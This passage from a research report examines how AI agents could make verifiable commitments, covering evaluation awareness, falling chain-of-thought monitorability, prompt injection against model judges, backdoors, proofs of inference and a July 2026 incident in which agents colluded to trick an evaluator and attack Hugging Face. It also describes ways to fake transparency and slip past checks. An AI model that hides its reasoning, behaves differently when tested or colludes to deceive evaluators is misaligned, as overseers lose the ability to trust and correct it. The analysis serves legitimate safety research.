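|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 39% | 2% |
| 0.89 | 67% | 9% |

More testing makes A much more cautious, but a system waiting for one large prize may need only a few opportunities. The tests also have to be independent, because if they share a feature that identifies them as tests, each one after the first adds little.

Some models mention, without being asked, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of doing this rose from 20% to 80% over its training. They also cite work in which similar reasoning emerged in OpenAI's o3 from training aimed only at improving its capabilities. Developers may therefore produce this awareness without intending to.

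A model that never mentions a test may still have recognised it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that a simple measurement of activations in six open models could distinguish evaluation prompts from real ones, with scores above 0.7 at the best layer. But when the models answered questions from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign of awareness. The measurement also poorly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. In the two models whose training stages the researchers could compare, the distinction was present before the developers trained them to act as assistants.

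*EvalDetectBench* measures whether models recognise a test, not whether they behave differently in it. It does cite several studies in which researchers altered the internal signal of test awareness and the model's safety-related behaviour changed. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

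### Reasoning shaped by a reward for looking good

Many models write out their reasoning before acting, and developers can penalise a model when a monitor finds misconduct in this text. Such training can remove the visible signs of misconduct without removing the misconduct, because the reward depends on what the monitor sees. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists training processes that can make written reasoning less informative, including direct pressure from a monitor and training that compresses the reasoning.

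In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. The model card reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card also says that Astra's chain of thought, or written reasoning, is significantly harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths. OpenAI researchers had co-authored a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out.

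These statements don't show that Astra hides anything. Forkast, a trade publication, links the less legible reasoning to a change in the model's architecture. It also reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of how well a model can control its written reasoning, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both claims are right, a partner reading Astra's reasoning would see less of what determines its decisions, and Astra would have more control over what the partner saw.

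Some of this loss may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, researchers further trained models whose reasoning had become less informative through compression. The models regained some of the lost monitorability and kept some of the reduction in length. A developer could use such training to make its own system easier to read. But a partner who sees only the finished text may be unable to tell whether the training made it reveal more of the system's reasoning or only made it more reassuring.

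### Documents that manipulate their reader

When a language model reads another system's code or written strategy, it receives that material and its own instructions as a single stream of text, so it may mistake part of the material for instructions. The material could contain passages meant to influence the model's verdict instead of describing the system. Security researchers call the general problem prompt injection.

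The experiments on program games didn't test faked transparency directly, but they show how much an agent could gain from it. In Glass's dictator game, a text that misled a judge into sharing would earn its author about five times what the dictator lost. In the 2013 tournament, the program with the highest average score exploited its readers more crudely, by using up the time they had to simulate it. Some deceptive agents in later program games planned misleading comments. Outside these experiments, some blockchain contracts similarly bait people who read their code.

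Removing the comments and informative names before reading code is an easy defence, and in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment it hardly affected accuracy. This wouldn't work for a strategy written in plain language, because removing the wording would remove the strategy too. A program that only checks mathematical proofs is immune to persuasion, but it can verify only systems simple enough to prove things about.

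### Arrangements made before the inspection

Even a perfect reading of a system's real procedure can mislead if the system has already acted. Suppose that before submitting to inspection, A launches a separate program that will later take goods worth 3 points from B. B correctly finds that A's procedure cooperates, so B cooperates too, and both get 2. The separate program then takes the goods, leaving A with 5 and B with −1.

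A hidden outside arrangement can cancel a commitment that looks sound. The theorems about program games exclude this case because they assume that payoffs depend only on the actions of the submitted programs. Schelling's house buyer also relied on an outside arrangement, a bet with a third party, but it bound him only because the seller could see it.

The same problem arises if a system changes something in its surroundings and then rebuilds itself to be readable. According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, ruling this out would take a lot of effort. B would have to investigate A's history and surroundings, with no obvious point at which to stop. B could avoid much of this work by inspecting A before it has had any contact with the outside world, but few systems worth bargaining with will be that new.

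A system's surroundings can also include other agents. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports on recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Inspecting one agent's weights would not show what the others had already learned and could pass on to it.

### The cost of hiding and the cost of detecting

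Whether inspection can support a promise depends on how much effort faking takes compared with checking. Suppose that a disguise always works but takes A some effort to build, measured in the game's points. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, A gains 1 point by cheating a cooperative partner, so cheating leaves A worse off once the disguise takes more than 1 point of effort. B gains 2 points if both cooperate instead of both defecting. Inspection can therefore support cooperation if B, using less than 2 points of effort, can force A to put 1 more point into a better disguise.

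With a temptation payoff of 12 instead of 3, A gains 10 points by cheating. B then has to lower A's payoff from cheating by 10 points while giving up less than 2 of its own, or less than 0.2 for each point A loses. If A uses the same disguise on a hundred partners, it spends a hundredth as much on it per deal, but the partners can share what their inspections find.

A trainer can feasibly plant the backdoors that the 2022 theorems cover, but detecting one by inspection would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

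Planting a backdoor and finding it take much closer to the same effort if the attacker has less control. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker that can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. If training plants a trigger condition this way, the condition can be learned from examples, so a defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover it. If the condition is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way.

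Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's recovery rose together when the trigger depended on a secret simple enough to learn, and both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard. In another test, with triggers of varying complexity, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker when the examples were labeled correctly. When the labels came from an existing tool for finding triggers, the defender needed more examples, and the gap grew as the triggers became more complex.

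This is the most direct measurement of the balance so far, but it assumes that the defender has examples of inputs that trigger the exception. In practice, these come from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigations of earlier incidents. A's first victim may have no such examples, so the result protects later partners more than the first. It also doesn't cover a developer that sets a model's weights directly.

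None of these measurements tests a system that designs its own disguise against a reader of similar ability and records the resources each uses. If systems with similar designs can read each other better, as Leskelä suggests, detection would be easier. But hiding could also be easier, since a system that resembles its reader can try out disguises on itself first. Leskelä also expects AI systems to differ in competence because of their different histories and fields of work. Even if B is the better reader overall, A may need to find only one of B's blind spots.

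## Engineering tests of proving which system is running

Reading a network doesn't help B if a different network makes the decision. Clifton's agenda illustrates this problem with two robots that exchange source code and then press buttons. It leaves open how B could know that the code controls the button, but suggests looking at physical zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a fact about an object without revealing anything else about it.

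To trust A's decision, B needs evidence for five claims:

1. A is using the weights that B inspected or agreed to.
2. The agreed software is running those weights.
3. The network receives the prompt and memory that A has declared.
4. The output A presents is the one this computation produced.
5. That output, and nothing else, controls the action.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. For example, a model with the right weights can still defect if prompted to, and a genuine output of "cooperate" has no effect if another program chooses the action.

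### Hashes of the weights

The first claim is the easiest to support. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file with the same hash. If A publishes the hash of its weights, anyone who later receives a file of weights can check whether it is the same file. A Merkle tree hashes the file in blocks and then hashes the hashes, so A can reveal one block and prove that it belongs to the original without revealing the rest.

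Cryptographers call the published string a commitment because it ties A to one file. The string doesn't constrain A's behaviour, since A could publish the hash of one network and run another.

### Attestation by hardware

An attestation is a signed statement, usually from a chip, about which software is running on a machine. It typically works as follows.

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
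2. When a protected program starts, the chip computes a hash of the software and encrypts the program's memory, so that the machine's operator can't read or alter it.
3. B sends a fresh random number, which prevents A from reusing an old answer. The chip signs the hash together with this number.
4. B checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hash against software that B has examined.

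The attested software can then hash the weights as it loads them and sign each prompt and output. Attestation can therefore support the first four claims, and it adds little overhead. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, in which protection reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 requests running at once and by 15.4% with one.

In exchange, B has to trust the manufacturer's keys, the chip's built-in software and its resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. Song adds that the method works only on particular chips. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the manufacturer's stated threat model for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. That exclusion is serious here because the machine probably stands in a building controlled by A's owner, whom B has reason to distrust.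 An owner who extracted a signing key could sign a false statement about any software. The attack might be too expensive for routine cheating but worthwhile for one large prize. Moving the machine to a neutral site would help, but B would then depend on whoever guards it.

Developers also want to use this technology to keep secrets. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect the company's model weights and its users' data.

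### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof supports the same claims without relying on any hardware. A proof of inference (running a trained model) shows that particular weights turned a particular prompt into a particular output. Before running the model, A publishes a commitment to its weights. During the run, A records the intermediate numbers and expresses the calculation as equations that all hold only if every step is correct. It then answers random challenges about these equations. In practice, the challenges come from a hash of A's earlier messages, so B can check the proof later without having taken part.

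Random challenges work because false claims about polynomials are easy to expose. Suppose A claims that two polynomials of degree 1,000 are identical. If they differ, they have the same value at no more than 1,000 points. If B compares them at one point picked at random from 2¹²⁴, its chance of missing the difference is at most 1,000/2¹²⁴, or about 5 in 10³⁵. A proof system turns a claim about a huge calculation into claims of this kind. In a zero-knowledge proof, random masking also hides the weights and the intermediate numbers.

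On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype it had tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter Meta model. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. At its measured speed, FlashProve would take about nine seconds to prove the same number.

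The table compares it with two other systems from the same month. The FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and the Sable figures come from Solberg's *Sable* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the model | 400 billion | 32 billion | 0.6 billion |
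| Proving speed | About 110 tokens a second | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 570 seconds for one reply |
| Proving time relative to ordinary running | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times | About 103 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 135 MiB | 8 MiB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19 seconds on one core | About 11 seconds |
| Weights stay secret | Yes | No | Intended, but not fully proved |

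The three teams measured "ordinary running" differently, so the ratios are only roughly comparable. Proving every reply would still multiply a provider's computing costs, but proving an occasional important decision is now cheap. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens.

These proofs cover a modified version of the model, which is a bigger problem than the computing they require. Chips normally run these models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step, so the result can depend on the order of additions and on which other requests the chip is handling. A proof needs exact equations, so FlashProve and Sable each prove an integer version of the model. With Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version's most likely next token matched the ordinary model's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Differences accumulate over a reply. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to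 Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the top choice of FlashProve's integer model at every position. On tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, the integer versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals, so the mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the integer version is worse. But because the two versions can give different replies, A has to make its decision with the integer version, and B has to have tested that version too.

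The equations can also hold when the actual numbers differ, because proof systems use arithmetic that wraps around at some large prime, as hours wrap around on a clock. Sable's prime is close to 2³¹, and some sums inside a large model reach 2³⁰. Solberg therefore proves limits on every quantity. Without them, a dishonest prover could alter the calculation and still pass. Errors in the code are another risk. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol secure in Lean, the proof-checking language that Duclaux and colleagues used, but according to Help Net Security, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

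Some of FlashProve's gaps directly affect agreements. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, doesn't check random sampling, and by default covers only a single token per proof. Solberg points out that a reply cut short passes FlashProve's check as if it were complete, so A could remove the condition from the end of a promise. Sable proves the whole reply, including the rule for when to stop, and handles up to 16,384 tokens.

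### Proofs that tolerate some cheating

Checking only a random sample of the calculation makes a proof faster to produce. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to all the intermediate numbers and then reveals those along one path through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM, a complete proof system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove a run. But the check does not detect an alteration away from the revealed path.

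FlashProve-Next, a project by the independent researcher Song, also samples. It proves ordinary floating-point inference within a margin for rounding, and can cover system prompts and reasoning that the provider keeps hidden. With the default settings, however, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, which requires cheating on a large part of the work. A betrayal may need only one changed token in a reply of 500, or 0.2%. Lowering the tolerance to 10% requires about 6.6 times as much proving and still lets a provider change 50 of those tokens. Song explicitly states that the system does not guarantee against small changes to the output.

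FlashProve-Next proves that the provider has a valid record of the calculation. A could therefore run the agreed network, prove that the network's output was "cooperate", and then act on the output of a second network. None of the three systems supports the fifth claim, that the output controls the action.

### Statistical checks on the output

Customers of commercial AI services already face a mild form of this problem, because they pay for a named model but receive text that could have come from another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined how a customer could detect a substitution and how a provider could avoid detection. The provider could use a compressed version of the model, answer randomly chosen requests with a different model, evade benchmark tests, or limit the information it returns.

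Later audits are quite accurate at detecting when a provider substitutes another model for every request. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's factual knowledge, where different models get different facts right. It detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 controls, though the auditor needs access to the official service for comparison. Partial substitution is harder to detect. According to Song, one established test fails if the provider substitutes another model for 20% of requests or fewer. *API-TAIL* (2026) aims to improve on this by first adjusting for differences that affect all the replies, such as how randomly the model chooses words, and then counting the individual replies that still look unlikely for the claimed model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates the share of requests sent to a substitute.

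An auditor that has the weights can rerun the model and compare the results. *DiFR* (2025) does this while allowing for small differences between chips. Song reports that it distinguishes a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect. B can use this method only if it has both A's weights and the full prompt.

All these methods gather evidence over many replies, but B cares most about a single reply. If A uses another model for one request in a thousand, there is a 61% chance that all 500 of B's test requests reach the genuine model. A is even more likely to escape detection if it can recognise the tests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of 17 unofficial resellers, adds that tests of this kind can't show whether a substitute is a compressed, retrained or different version, and that a sufficiently close imitation could escape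 them. A copy that differs from the agreed network only when A would gain from betrayal would be a very close imitation.

### Identity and behaviour

Proving which network is running doesn't show what the network will do. A network with a hidden exception passes every identity check, because the exception is part of the weights that A committed to. If the exception led the network to betray B, a proof of inference would confirm only that the network had computed that output correctly.

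Identity checks let B spend weeks testing a copy of a network and then confirm that the same network is making the decision. Anthropic suggests that outside evaluators use them the same way, since evaluators currently can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. The evidence about behaviour still has to come from the reading tools and tests described earlier, with all their weaknesses.

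Even a fully proved decision depends on its inputs. FlashProve-Next can show that a hidden prompt is the one the provider committed to, but B doesn't learn what instructions it contains. The proof also doesn't show that information from outside tools is true. If A is a conditional cooperator and its owner feeds it a false report that B has defected, A will defect in good faith and every proof will still be valid.

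### Retraining, successors and second agents

Clifton lists the ability to modify oneself or create successors among the features of AI that could change how commitment works. If A's owner retrains it after the agreement, the hash of its weights changes, and B will notice if it checks again before each dealing. But by then B may already have delivered its side of the bargain. A proof about A's weights also doesn't cover cases where A leaves them unchanged but transfers its assets to a successor that promised nothing, or where the owner runs a second agent that takes back what A conceded, as in the earlier example of a separate program that takes B's goods.

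B might accept a retrained version if it could verify the retraining. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports on zero-knowledge proofs of training. For a challenge of 512 tokens, proving the steps it covers took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Real training uses vastly more text, so a proof of every step is still far off. Even such a proof would show only that the owner followed the agreed training method, which can still change a disposition that B relied on.

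### Locking a decision to a fixed network

A could instead give up the power to substitute another system, which is what the commenter on Leskelä's post had in mind when proposing to bind a system to an inspected network. Suppose a program holds A's payment and releases or withholds it only on receiving a valid proof that the agreed network made that decision. Retraining A or creating a successor then has no effect on the payment, because the new system can't produce the proof. For assets that a program can hold, this also supports the fifth claim. For a physical act, B would have to inspect the machinery between the output and the button and make sure that no one can rewire it.

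A fixed network can't take account of anything its designers failed to foresee. The standard payoffs give a rough idea of the cost. Suppose that without the lock both players defect and get 0, and that with it A gets 2 if things go as expected. With probability s, something unforeseen happens and the frozen decision costs A a loss of L. A then expects 2(1 − s) − Ls, so the lock is worthwhile only if

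s < 2/(2 + L).

The chance of such a surprise must be below 9% if L is 20, and below 0.2% if L is 1,000. The lock is therefore much better suited to short agreements about familiar matters than to a general promise to keep the peace.

A way out would limit the loss but weaken the promise. If A can release itself in an emergency, B has to verify that the emergency is real. If A needs B's permission, B can demand something in return. The lock also prevents A's developers from correcting a fault. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* similarly criticizes automatic commitment mechanisms for lacking flexibility and corrigibility (openness to correction).

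Timing could make the problem worse. Clifton asks whether agents that are becoming harder to read will want to commit while others can still read them. If they do, old and simple networks could decide matters that arise long after those networks were designed.

### The price of disclosure

Proofs and inspections can reveal more than the fact in question. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. A single GPU working continuously on requests of 4,096 tokens would produce that many in about three weeks. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, and Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that the time taken to produce a proof could leak information about the weights. Song argues that if a system's internal values sometimes prevent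 it from producing a proof, someone who counts the failures over many requests can learn about those values.

Governments know this difficulty from arms control. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) discusses work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms treaties are rare mainly because inspection thorough enough to prove compliance also threatens the inspected state's security. An inspector who confirms that an army lacks a particular weapon may find out which weapons it does have. Later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggests that inspection reveals most when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and when the technology is used across much of a country's economy and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about a ban on developing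 superintelligence, because developing it would require huge data centres that other states could observe from outside.

A trained network has the same problem on a small scale. The weights that determine whether A keeps agreements also contain whatever else A has learned, and nobody knows how to show B what determines whether A keeps agreements without also revealing the rest.

B could also use the disclosed network against A. With a copy, B can rehearse a negotiation thousands of times at no risk. Suppose mutual cooperation produces 4 points to divide and A would accept as little as 0.1 rather than get nothing. B can find this out from the copy, offer 0.1 and keep 3.9. B could also search the copy for an unusual message that makes A accept a bad deal, then send it once, in the real negotiation. A can protect itself against the low offer by adopting, before disclosure, a procedure that refuses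 unfair splits whoever proposes them, but it has no comparable defence against a weakness it doesn't know about.

### Inspection that releases only a verdict

An ideal inspection, as Katzke and Futerman describe it, would reveal only whether a party complies. A sealed environment is an attempt to build one. The secure box that DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed for conditional disclosure is one version, and attestation could be used to implement it. A and B agree on a question and an inspecting program, then load the program and A's weights into a protected machine with no other connection to the outside. Each party uses attestation to confirm what the machine is running. The program examines or tests A's network, outputs "pass" or "fail", and deletes everything else.

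The two sides also have to limit the number of questions, because each yes-or-no verdict can reveal up to one bit of information. If B may ask whether A would accept less than a given price, and choose each new price after seeing the last answer, seven verdicts are enough to locate A's limit to within 1% of the possible range, since 2⁷ is 128.

Restricting the output to a verdict also keeps B from noticing what it didn't ask about. Clifton observes that a country closely monitoring another would probably detect efforts to build a doomsday device. A verdict on an agreed question would reveal such a project only if the question covered it.

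The verdict is only as reliable as the inspecting program. If that program is short, both sides can read it, but it probably can't judge a large network. If the program is itself a large network, A can't be sure that B hasn't biased it, and B can't be sure that A's weights don't contain something that misleads it. B also never sees the reasons for a verdict, so it is unlikely to notice a mistake.

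A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed machine for simple tests. A would prove that its committed weights gave acceptable answers to an agreed list of questions, without revealing the weights. At FlashProve's speed, a test of 1,000 questions with 1,000 tokens each would take about two and a half hours on one GPU. B should choose the questions only after A has committed to its weights, because otherwise A could train a network specifically to pass them.

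### A shared arbiter

A sealed machine protects A's secrets but doesn't make the inspector better at reading. The far more powerful arbiter that Leskelä considers is meant to solve that problem. Leskelä describes three ways it could come about. AI companies or safety organisations could build it in advance. AI systems could build it together after deployment, each watching the others. Or a single, unusually credible agent could offer the service in return for resources and security.

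Leskelä's own main objection concerns the resources the arbiter uses. In the standard game, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation creates 4 points, so a verdict that uses more than 4 points of resources is not worth having. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that this may matter less in the long run, because parties that run out of valuable agreements to verify may have already settled into cooperation and so no longer need the arbiter. A less resource-intensive alternative is for ordinary agents to sell one another evaluations of particular contracts, so that nobody has to maintain a central system.

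The parties would also have to trust the arbiter. If they built it together, they could each contribute to the random numbers used in training, so that none of them could plant a backdoor that depends on controlling those numbers. But the arbiter would be more capable than any of its builders and would probably be a large network, so they would be even less able to read it than to read each other.

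The arbiter's clients would also come to depend on it. A commenter on Leskelä's post asked whether building an arbiter amounts to creating a singleton, a single agent with power over all the others. An arbiter that only gives verdicts has less power than a government, but if it wrongly declared a party untrustworthy, that party could lose every agreement that relied on the arbiter's word. The arbiter could also make extortion easier by certifying threats. Leskelä hopes the builders would include a rule against this, since extortion makes the participants worse off on average.

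## Observations of smart contracts and deployed AI agents

Smart contracts are programs that hold a payment and release it on fixed terms. They run on blockchains such as Ethereum, and many already control real money. They are the closest existing case of public code that binds whoever adopts it, and their history shows how well people read such code when mistakes are expensive. AI agents are also in commercial use, but much less is public about how they make decisions.

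### How a smart contract binds

Ferreira Torres, Steichen and State (2019), in *The Art of The Scam*, describe how a contract on Ethereum works.

1. A developer writes the program, and a compiler translates it into bytecode, the low-level instructions that the network runs.
2. A transaction stores the bytecode on the blockchain under its own address. After that, nobody can edit it.
3. Anyone can call the contract by sending a transaction to that address, with or without a payment in ether, Ethereum's currency.
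4. The computers that check new blocks run the bytecode and record the new balances. The caller pays a fee for each instruction, so a program that would otherwise run forever stops when the fee runs out.

Suppose A wants to exchange 3 ether for a digital token that B owns. Whoever transfers first risks the other keeping both the ether and the token. A smart contract can instead hold each party's deposit, swap the deposits once both have arrived, and return a lone deposit after a deadline. Both parties can read these terms beforehand, and neither needs to trust the other or a court.

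The promise is credible because the program that A and B read also moves the assets. According to *A Data Science Approach for Honeypot Detection in Ethereum* (2019), the blockchain enforces that contracts run exactly as programmed. This links output to action, which proofs of inference do not do, but only for assets that the blockchain records.

Checking a contract still takes work. It may contain an instruction that destroys it and sends its balance elsewhere. Most contracts are also public only as bytecode, which few people can follow. When Ferreira Torres and colleagues wrote their paper, Etherscan, a website for browsing Ethereum, offered source code for about 50,000 contracts, while their dataset contained just over 2 million.

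### The DAO attack

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract, and anyone could read its code before investing. In 2016, an attacker used a flaw in that code to withdraw other investors' ether. Ferreira Torres and colleagues put the combined losses from this attack and a 2017 attack on the Parity wallet, another Ethereum program, at more than $400 million.

The flaw, called reentrancy, was that the contract sent a withdrawal before reducing the recipient's recorded balance. If the recipient was itself a program, it could respond to the payment by requesting another before the first request had finished. The contract would pay again because the recorded balance hadn't changed yet. A recipient with a balance of 1 ether that withdrew it ten times this way would receive 10 ether.

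The code was public and unaltered, and the network ran it as written, but its developers and investors had not foreseen what it would do. Full transparency and reliable execution were therefore not enough to make the contract work as people expected.

Most of Ethereum's participants then adopted a change to the network's software that returned the money. A minority refused and kept the original blockchain running. The contract's code was binding only as long as the people running the network chose not to overrule it, much as Schelling's house buyer was bound only as long as nobody released him from his bet. Ferreira Torres and colleagues write that trust in a blockchain rests on the assumption that most participants follow its rules.

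### Contracts written to be misread

The DAO's developers made a mistake, but other developers have deliberately misled people who read their code. A honeypot contract appears to have a flaw that lets anyone take its money if they first send some of their own. A second, less obvious feature traps the reader's payment, and the creator later withdraws everything.

In one type of honeypot contract, the creator leaves, say, 1 ether in the contract as bait. The code, which anyone can read, appears to pay out the whole balance, plus the caller's own payment, to anyone who sends at least as much as the contract holds. A reader sends 1 ether, expecting to get 2 back. But under Ethereum's public rules, the payment is added to the contract's balance before the code runs, so the code compares the payment of 1 ether with a balance of 2 and pays nothing.

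Other types exploited what Etherscan displayed:

- **Hidden code.** The website cut off long lines, so some creators put a long run of spaces before the code that blocked withdrawals. In one example, the trap worked only on Ethereum's main network. A careful reader who tried the contract on a test network first would have received the money.
- **A substituted program.** The page showed the source of a harmless logging program, but the contract actually called a different program, which blocked withdrawals.
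- **A hidden change.** The website left out calls between contracts that carried no payment. A creator could use such a call to change a stored setting, and readers would go on believing that the old setting applied.

Ferreira Torres and colleagues wrote HoneyBadger, a tool that searches for eight such techniques. The 2 million contracts in their data contained 151,935 distinct programs, and the tool flagged 460 of these as honeypots. The researchers could check the source code of 323 and confirmed that 282 were honeypots. The confirmed honeypots had made a total profit of $90,118 from 240 victims, at the exchange rates when the creators withdrew the money. These figures are lower bounds, since the tool finds only techniques it has been programmed to recognise.

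Only about 37% of the confirmed honeypots caught anyone, and most of those caught a single victim. Later readers could see earlier transactions and, in some cases, comments on Etherscan. Of the 87 honeypots that attracted comments, mostly warnings, 16 caught someone before the first comment and only 4 did so afterwards. The comments therefore seem to have protected later readers, although some creators also withdrew their bait after a comment appeared.

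Honeypot victims differ from typical readers of contracts. Many were trying to take money by exploiting an apparent mistake, and about 55% of the honeypots that caught someone did so within a day of appearing. Victims may have hurried for fear that someone else would take the money first. A partner with weeks to examine an agreement would probably be better at spotting a trap.

### What carries over to AI systems

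Honeypots give real examples of three problems that earlier sections covered mostly through theory or experiments. The balance trap misled people who had the complete code. With the substituted program, the code on display was not the code that ran. The trap that paid out on test networks needed only one condition to behave well under testing. A system that recognises evaluations could do the same much less obviously.

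The honeypots also depended on reliable enforcement. Victims sent money because they trusted the contract to run as written, and it did. Hardware attestation or a cryptographic proof that a particular network was making a decision would likewise give a partner who had misread that network more confidence in a bad deal.

The remedy for contracts carries over less well to AI agents, because no tool comparable to HoneyBadger can work through the behaviour of a large neural network. HoneyBadger treats a contract's inputs as unknown quantities and works out which paths through the program each condition allows. It finished within 30 minutes for 98% of the programs and covered about 91% of their code on average. Ferreira Torres and colleagues explain that this is feasible because most contracts are short and fairly simple, and because Ethereum's fees limit their size.

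Contracts also don't learn, so a warning about a trap in one stays accurate for as long as the contract exists and applies to every exact copy. A warning about an AI system may be out of date after its next round of training. An AI system might also adapt a trap to a particular reader, which a honeypot can't do. Readers lost money to contracts even though these differences make them a favourable case for transparency.

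### What deployed agents disclose

Developers of commercial AI agents mostly keep the agents' decision procedures private. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. It relies on public information and corrections from developers and did not test the agents' behaviour, so the counts below reflect what developers document.

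| Feature | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Product is entirely closed source | 23 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| Publishes stable identifiers and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Identifies itself to websites in a way that resembles an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| Signs its web requests cryptographically | 1 |
| Has a published safety report on the agent itself, not only on its underlying model | 4 |
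| Has documented testing by a third party | 3 |

The seven agents that aren't entirely closed have open frameworks. A framework is the software that passes instructions to a model and carries out its choices. Reading the framework can show which tools an agent may use and when it has to ask permission, but not what the model will choose. Nearly all 30 agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose weights are private.

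Often, no single company could disclose the whole procedure. HubSpot, for example, lets businesses build agents from templates on top of OpenAI's models. The business can't inspect the model, and HubSpot can't foresee every way the business will use the agent. A partner would need information from all three companies.

Some AI agents do not identify themselves as agents. Amazon threatened legal action against the company Perplexity because its browser agent, Comet, did not do so. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, signs each web request, and a website can check the signature against a published key. The signature proves where a request came from, but not why the agent sent it or what it will do next.

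### Protocols that leave agents opaque

Standards for communication between agents follow the same approach. Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, which connects an agent to tools and data. Six, all business platforms, support Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents built by different companies work together.

An agent that uses A2A publishes an "Agent Card", which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a file that lists the agent's identity, capabilities, address and authentication requirements. Another agent can then send it a task, follow the task's status and receive the result. The protocol treats each agent as opaque to its partner, so the partner gets no access to the agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

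This opacity is deliberate. One goal listed in version 0.2.1 of the A2A specification is for agents to exchange information "without needing access to each other's internal state, memory, or tools", and the release candidate for version 1.0 keeps that goal. Companies can therefore connect their agents without revealing trade secrets or agreeing on a common design.

An Agent Card declares what an agent can do but does not show how it decides. Suppose a seller's agent has a card listing "quote prices" and "accept orders". An agent that honours its quotes would have the same card as one that raises the price once the buyer has no time to look elsewhere. If the buyer's agent sees only the card, the seller can switch from the first agent to the second undetected. The theorem of Duclaux and colleagues on undetectable deviations therefore implies that exchanging such cards can't make cooperation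 a pure equilibrium in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma.

Even without mutual transparency, a verified identity can support trust through law, reputation and repeated business. These may be enough to explain why deployed agents keep their agreements when they do.

An agent may also know which model family its partner belongs to. Because so few families are in use, two agents that meet will often share one. A shared family is a crude basis for the similarity-based cooperation described earlier, since two agents built on the same model can have different instructions, tools and owners.

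### Coordination in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents coordinated for several days without any known inspection of one another's internals. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI to examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of those agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

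The agents coordinated through messages, files and improvised rules. They assigned one another work and used the words "hold" and "veto" to stop others from interfering with shared projects. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages. At least 19 agents published keys, and METR counted 429 signed messages.

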